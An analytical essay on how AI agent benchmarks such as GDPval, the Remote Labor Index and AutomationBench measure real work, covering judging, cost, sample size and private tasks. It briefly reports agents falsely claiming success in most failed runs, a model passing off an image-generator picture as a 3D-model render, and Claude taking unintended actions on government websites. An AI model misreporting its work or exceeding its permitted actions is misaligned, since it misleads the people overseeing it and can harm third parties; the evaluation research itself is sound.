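Other projects have had the same difficulty. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and repair them. Askayo (2026), in *Project Glasswing Update*, relays Anthropic's account that open-source maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws disclosed to them, that a patch took about two weeks on average, and that several maintainers had asked the company to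 slow down.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record by November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. VulnCheck, a security company, argues that the programme overwhelms maintainers with findings of little value. But the 0.6% fix rate makes maintainers look slower than they are, because most findings had never reached them. In September, VulnCheck counted 202 flaws that maintainers had fixed and 2,096 that they had received but not confirmed as fixed, a fix rate of about 9%. More than 90% of all the findings were still waiting for someone to validate and report them.

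The public record also leaves out much of the programme because it covers only open-source projects. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that it therefore omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and privately repair in their own products. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws across the programme. Large companies can also repair flaws in bulk. CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities* lists 318 that the software company Atlassian fixed in a single November update, though it isn't clear how many AI found. The same model may therefore do far more for a company with hundreds of security engineers than for a few volunteers, and no suite score would show the difference.

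Very few of the flaws seem to have led to attacks. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. This doesn't mean AI is poor at attacking, because Anthropic reported the flaws to the people who could fix them. Attackers who find flaws with AI have good reason to keep them secret, so public records will undercount their successes. Testing whether scores predict attacks would require comparing models with different scores, but VulnCheck's count covers only one company's models.

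Defenders also have to choose between risks, often before they know which is greater. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public. This lets more people help assess and repair them, but attackers also learn of each flaw before a repair exists. Stenberg accepts that risk because the maintainers could not keep up otherwise. Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero, is putting similar pressure on everyone else. *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the deadline will shrink to 30 days in 2028. A team that takes two weeks on average to repair a flaw can meet that deadline only if it can start as soon as the report arrives.

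## How could the suites be extended?

Curl's maintainers need hours or days to assess each report, because only someone who knows how people use the program can decide whether a fault matters. A suite that graded such decisions would also need experts' time. Wang and colleagues trace the narrow range of current suites to "methodological convenience". Some newer suites give up part of this convenience, and as a result they cost more, produce noisier results or use tests that nobody can repeat exactly.

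### Assignments from more occupations

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to cover professional work well beyond software. The company started from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector it picked the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work is digital, which gave 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Each task contains a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's finished version. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a spreadsheet of prices.

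To score a model, OpenAI shows another expert in the same occupation the request and two or more finished versions, without saying who made them. The expert ranks the versions, and the model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beats or ties with the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results with 47.6%, and by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%. The experts could sometimes guess which version came from a model, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally gave its own name.

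These comparisons are expensive. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work, and experts needed 109 minutes to judge a model's version, at a cost of about $86. OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model. At $86 each, these would cost about $170,000, though the cost per model would be lower if an expert ranked several models' work in one sitting.

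Epoch AI points out that models passed GDPval's human baseline soon after its release, while AI's effect on the economy stayed muted, and concludes that the benchmark doesn't fully reflect real jobs. That may be right, but slow economic effects are weak evidence against the scores. Electricity, as Patwardhan and colleagues note, took decades to spread through the economy.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses complete freelance projects instead of assignments written for a test. The researchers bought most of them as samples of past work from freelancers on the freelancing site Upwork, for $41 each on average. The final set has 240 projects, each with the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. The projects originally took people 29 hours and cost $633 on average. One of the longest took 60 hours and involved making a 3D model and five animations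 of a pair of earbuds. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work and whether it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's did.

The best agent in the first results succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) relays Anthropic's figure of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

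Better test conditions account for part of this rise. Brand and Burnham report that agents in the first evaluations had one hour and little of the software they needed. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their drafts. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, so a full run could cost up to $36,000, excluding judging.

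GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both try to measure economically valuable work, but in February 2026 the best scores were 74% and about 4% respectively. Most of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are multimedia work, which models were worse at, and they take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks. Models do worse on GDPval tasks that take people longer, but their success on the Remote Labor Index stays flat or rises slightly with human working time, so METR's time horizon would make no sense there. For example, current agents can't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they may take only minutes to make digital art that takes a person hours.

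Other suites focus on office work. *JobBench*, which uses tasks that professionals want to delegate, is partly a response to GDPval. It argues that choosing tasks for their economic value treats AI mainly as a way to take over people's work. APEX-Agents, from the data company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Its file systems include duplicates and unfinished work from unrelated projects.

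AutomationBench is the most instructive of these suites. It comes from Zapier, whose software connects business applications. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes one task, in which the agent has to record that Meridian Corp has signed a deal and then notify the right team. The simulated customer database lists three companies with nearly the same name. The exchange rate and the customer's category each appear twice, and one of the two entries is out of date. The rules for notifying teams are in an old email, and an urgent support case is filed under Meridian's parent company.

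A program then checks six facts about the final state of the simulated company. Three of these are that particular teams did not receive the notice, so an agent can't pass by emailing everyone. This task shows that a program can grade work with hidden context if the designer hid the information and knows the right answer. But the agent can't ask anyone a question, and a real company may not have a recorded right answer. Agents also tend to overlook their own mistakes. In one analysis of failed runs, they wrongly reported success in 72% to 91% of cases, depending on the model.

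| Suite | Human time per task | Who or what judges | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Experts, comparing unlabelled versions | 47.6% in 2025, 74% in February 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | People, as a client would | 2.5% in 2025, 41.3% in November 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | A model with a rubric | 30% in February 2026 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Not given | A program | 51% in July 2026 |
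| AutomationBench | Not given | A program | 43% (human resources) to 68% (marketing and operations) in December 2026 |

EnterpriseOps-Gym is another suite of multi-step office work. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs it and grades the results by the final state of the databases. The percentages in the table cannot be compared with each other because the suites use different tasks and standards of success.

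### Who judges the result?

A rubric is a list of points that a good answer must satisfy, which a person or a model checks one by one. Rubrics suit work with definite facts, such as whether a data breach falls under European privacy law. Mazeika and colleagues tried them on freelance projects but found that a design could satisfy every point and still look unprofessional, so they switched to grading each project as a whole.

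Holistic judges often disagree. On GDPval, human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and a model OpenAI trained to imitate them agreed with them 66% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used three small models as GDPval judges, which agreed with each other in 72% to 77% of comparisons. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), but with so few comparisons the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

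Judges on the Remote Labor Index agreed more than 94% of the time, but this doesn't show that they could agree on which work was good, because almost all the work they saw was bad. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). Agreement among GDPval's experts is more informative, because the best models won or tied about half of their comparisons and random judges would have agreed much less.

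An AI judge can also agree with people on average for one group of agents and then misjudge the next. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. The researchers adjusted its threshold until it accepted about the same share of older models' work as people did (3.3%), then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
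|---|---|---|
| Older models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models almost as people did (a rank correlation of 0.90) but overstated the scores of the two newer models by factors of 2.9 and 2.3. In one GPT-5.5 project that suggests why, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model and produced an attractive picture with an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes, and agents are still weak at operating 3D modeling software.

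Researchers can try to correct for a judge's errors. If *T* is the share of work that people would accept, the judge accepts

*A* = *sT* + *f*(1 − *T*)

where *s* is the share of good work that the judge accepts and *f* the share of bad work that it accepts. Suppose *s* is 90%. For the older models, *f* must then have been close to zero, but for GPT-5.5 it was about 13%. A correction based on the older models would have put GPT-5.5's score at about 20%, even further from the truth. The correction therefore works only if people judge a fresh sample of each new model's work. Without that, an AI judge is good enough to rank models but not to say how much of their work a client would accept.

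### Adding mess on purpose

The simplest way to measure the effect of messiness is to give agents a clean and a messy version of the same task. Patwardhan and colleagues did this by cutting GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests and struggled in particular to work out the context. But the cuts removed several kinds of information at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

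The suites could be extended with an experiment that varies each factor separately. One of its tasks could be the billing report from the earlier example, with four factors that the designer can switch on or off.

| Factor | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The report must run in under two minutes | The report is "slow again" |
| Context | The instructions explain why a colleague removed the index | The explanation is in an old email and a change log |
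| Colleague | A simulated administrator answers questions | Nobody replies |
| Deadline | The agent can finish at any time | Finance needs a total by nine on a simulated clock |

Four factors with two settings each give 16 versions of every task. To estimate how much an unclear goal lowers success, researchers would compare average success in the eight versions that state the goal with the average in the eight that don't. The other three factors are balanced between the two groups, so they can't explain the difference. Researchers could use the same 16 versions to estimate the effect of each factor.

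Testing all the combinations also shows how the factors affect each other. The invented success rates below are averages over the other two factors.

| | Nobody replies | A colleague answers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal stated | 70% | 70% |
| Goal not stated | 40% | 62% |

Asking a colleague recovers 22 of the 30 points that the agent loses when nobody states the goal. Researchers who started from a clear task and added only a colleague would miss this effect and conclude that colleagues make no difference. An agent that scored 40% in both cells of the bottom row would have a different weakness, because it either doesn't ask or can't use the answer.

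With 30 tasks, the design needs 480 runs per agent. Comparing 240 of these runs with the other 240 gives an estimate of each factor's effect, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points if the runs were independent and half succeeded. Both groups include every task, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out, which can make the estimate more precise. But if an unclear goal greatly reduces success on some tasks and barely affects others, 30 tasks may still be too few to estimate the average reduction well.

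Researchers could halve the cost by running a balanced set of eight versions. They could still estimate each factor's average effect, but they could no longer separate the effects of some combinations of factors. For example, they could not distinguish the benefit of having a colleague when the goal is unclear from any extra harm caused by combining scattered context with a deadline.

People would have to attempt the versions too, since a vague request also makes work harder for them. Nobody could do two versions of the same task, because they would remember the first. At four hours per attempt, one attempt at each of the 480 versions would take 1,920 hours and cost $96,000 at the $50 an hour that METR paid in its second trial. Simulated colleagues are another problem, because they tend to be more helpful than real ones.

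Agents can't yet write such tasks cheaply. In *AutoDataBench*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five agents to write new tasks for three suites, including Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench. A task counted as usable only if a particular model solved it one to four times in six attempts. Between 75% and 85% of the tasks missed this range, and no agent scored above 20 out of 100. Giving the best agent four times as long raised its score considerably but hardly changed the cost of each usable task.

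Testing agents on clean and messy versions of the same task could be worth the expense. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, but they compared different tasks, which may have differed in other ways. With paired versions, researchers could be much more confident that the messiness itself caused the drop in performance. Repeating the experiment on each new generation of models would show whether the drop is shrinking, which is what forecasters most need to know about messy work.

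### Long trials in real settings

In a long open-ended trial, an agent works toward a real goal for days or weeks. It might maintain a small open-source project for a month, answering users and deciding which bugs to fix. Reviewers then read the full log as well as the result. They can see in the log whether the agent reached a good result by luck, or noticed a risk and sensibly stopped, which a single final score wouldn't show.

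*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) comes close to this by testing six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard it expects of its employees. METR's test of whether models could design useful evaluations was similar, because the judges wanted the results for their own work. Both tests therefore set a realistic standard, but each covers only the kinds of work one organisation does. A bank or a hospital might set a very different standard.

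Reading logs takes a lot of time. An average attempt on SWE-Marathon uses 27 million tokens. If a tenth of those are new text and the rest are earlier text processed again, the log contains about two million words, which would take a person about 135 hours to read at 250 words a minute. In practice, reviewers would have to use a model to find the passages that matter. Because that model could miss a bad decision, they would also need to read some passages chosen at random.

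Nobody can rerun a real month with another agent. Users will have asked different questions, and the first agent will have changed the project. Researchers can get more data from each trial by scoring individual decisions, in line with the advice of Wang and colleagues to evaluate intermediate steps. But an agent that misunderstands its goal will make many bad decisions for the same reason. If a trial contains *m* decisions with a correlation of ρ between them, *n* decisions in total are worth only

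*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose researchers run 20 trials with 50 decisions each, and the correlation is 0.2. Their 1,000 decisions then carry as much information as about 93 independent ones.

Mistakes in a real setting can also harm people. After Claude took unintended actions on government websites, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A trial could require a person to approve every message and payment, but the agent would no longer be working alone, and the approver's judgement would affect the result. These trials are therefore better for finding new kinds of failure than for estimating how common they are. Once researchers have found a kind of failure, they can write repeatable tasks that test for it.

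### Checking scores against the field

A suite score would be more useful if researchers knew how much real work earlier agents had finished at different scores. Suppose one agent scored 60% on a suite and finished 30% of a company's jobs, while a later agent scored 80% and finished 45%. Researchers could draw a straight line through these points on a log-odds scale, which METR's curve also uses, and predict that an agent scoring 90% will finish about 58%. They could publish this prediction before the company tries the new agent. If the agent finished only 47%, they would learn that higher scores no longer bring the same improvement in real work.

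Two agents are far too few to fit a reliable line, and a company may see only a handful of clearly different models in a year. Calibrating each kind of work separately would help. OpenAI's agents were far better at monitoring training runs than at writing inference code, so a single line for all research work would be wrong about both. Separate calibration needs enough suite tasks and company records for each kind of work, with success defined the same way in both.

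Delegation records like OpenAI's take little extra effort to collect because the company already produces them in its work, but researchers choose which jobs to delegate, which biases the records. Randomised trials remove that bias if people accept the assignment, which many developers in METR's second trial did not. A trial that randomly assigned each job to last year's agent or this year's might avoid this problem, because nobody would have to work without AI. It couldn't measure the total benefit of AI, but it could show whether an agent that scores ten points higher on a suite also makes people faster.

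Transcripts of agents' sessions are a third source of field data. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists automated analysis of coding transcripts among the alternatives it has explored now that its randomised trials have become unreliable. A model can, for example, read each session and estimate how long the work would have taken the person without AI. The time saved is that estimate minus the time the person spent on the session. This method doesn't require anyone to work without AI, and researchers can apply it to thousands of sessions.

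How much time agents save depends on what people would have done without AI. Suppose an engineer spends ten hours a week directing agents, and the transcripts contain work that would have taken 40 hours by hand. The apparent saving is 30 hours. But if the engineer would never have done half of that work by hand, the agents saved only ten hours. The other half may still be valuable, but it didn't save the engineer 20 hours. The time estimates may also be wrong, since even experts' estimates for METR's tasks were often off by a factor of two or more.

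The three methods have different weaknesses, so agreement between them would be good evidence. A company could run a small trial on a random sample of jobs and use the results to correct the estimates from its transcripts, much as human judges can correct an AI judge.

### How many tasks are enough?

When tasks are expensive, designers use fewer of them, which makes the measured success rate less precise. If an agent has a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. With 30 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 32% to 68%.

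| Independent tasks | 95% interval for a measured 50% |
|---|---|
| 30 | 32% to 68% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% |

GDPval's full set has 30 tasks per occupation, and the published subset has only five. The full set's overall score is fairly precise, but a score of 50% on its 30 tasks for accountants could come from an agent that usually fails at such tasks or from one that usually succeeds. To get an interval of plus or minus five points for each of the 44 occupations, OpenAI would need 17,600 tasks. At GDPval's average value of $391 per task, the professionals' work would be worth about $6.9 million, not counting the work of reviewing the tasks and judging models.

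The same limit applies to long tasks. Even METR's enlarged suite has only 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, about as many as in the 30-task example, and repeated runs on the same tasks add little information.

Researchers need more precision to detect smaller changes. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 scored 15.8%, with an interval of about 12% to 21%, and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, far outside that interval. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 scored 2.5% and 2.08%, a difference of one project. A comparison between two agents is more precise when both attempt the same tasks. Two agents scoring near 50% on separate sets of 30 tasks would have to differ by about 25 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

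### Public tasks and private ones

When designers publish their tasks, anyone can check them for faults, as happened in the audits of SWE-bench Pro, but developers can also train models on the tasks. Mercor has written new tasks in the style of GDPval and kept them private. It compares models' scores on the public tasks with their scores on its extended version.

| Model | Original public tasks | Mercor's extended version |
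|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 has the lowest score of the five models on the public tasks and the highest on Mercor's private ones. Greater difficulty alone would lower all the scores, but it wouldn't obviously explain why Fable 5 moves from last place to first. The other models may have benefited more from familiarity with the public tasks. Mercor's tasks could also require a different mix of skills, but outsiders can't check this because they can't see the tasks.

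Keeping tasks private has hindered research on the Remote Labor Index too. Its designers keep 230 of the 240 projects secret, and Wang and colleagues had only nine available when they measured how much human work the suites cover. Their result for the index, 21.7% of job families, is therefore based on only those nine projects. Readers also have to trust that the other projects have clear briefs and that the judges apply the same standard to every model.

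Keeping a suite's tasks private stops models from memorising the answers, but developers can still train them on similar tasks. Zapier calculates AutomationBench leaderboard scores on private tasks, but it also publishes 600 tasks and suggests that developers can use partial credit as a reward in reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that Xiaomi's models improved steadily on AutomationBench during a training run that included general office workflows. After such training, the score may overstate progress on office work that is very different from the benchmark's tasks.

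Designers can reduce the conflict between public and private tasks. If they write one large pool and publish a random half, the two halves will be about equally hard, so a large gap between a model's scores on them would suggest the model had been exposed to the public half. They could also let independent auditors inspect the private half, and publish it once newer tasks have replaced it. Each replacement costs as much as the original tasks did, and the new tasks need to be as hard as the old ones, because otherwise a change in scores could come from the tasks instead of the models.
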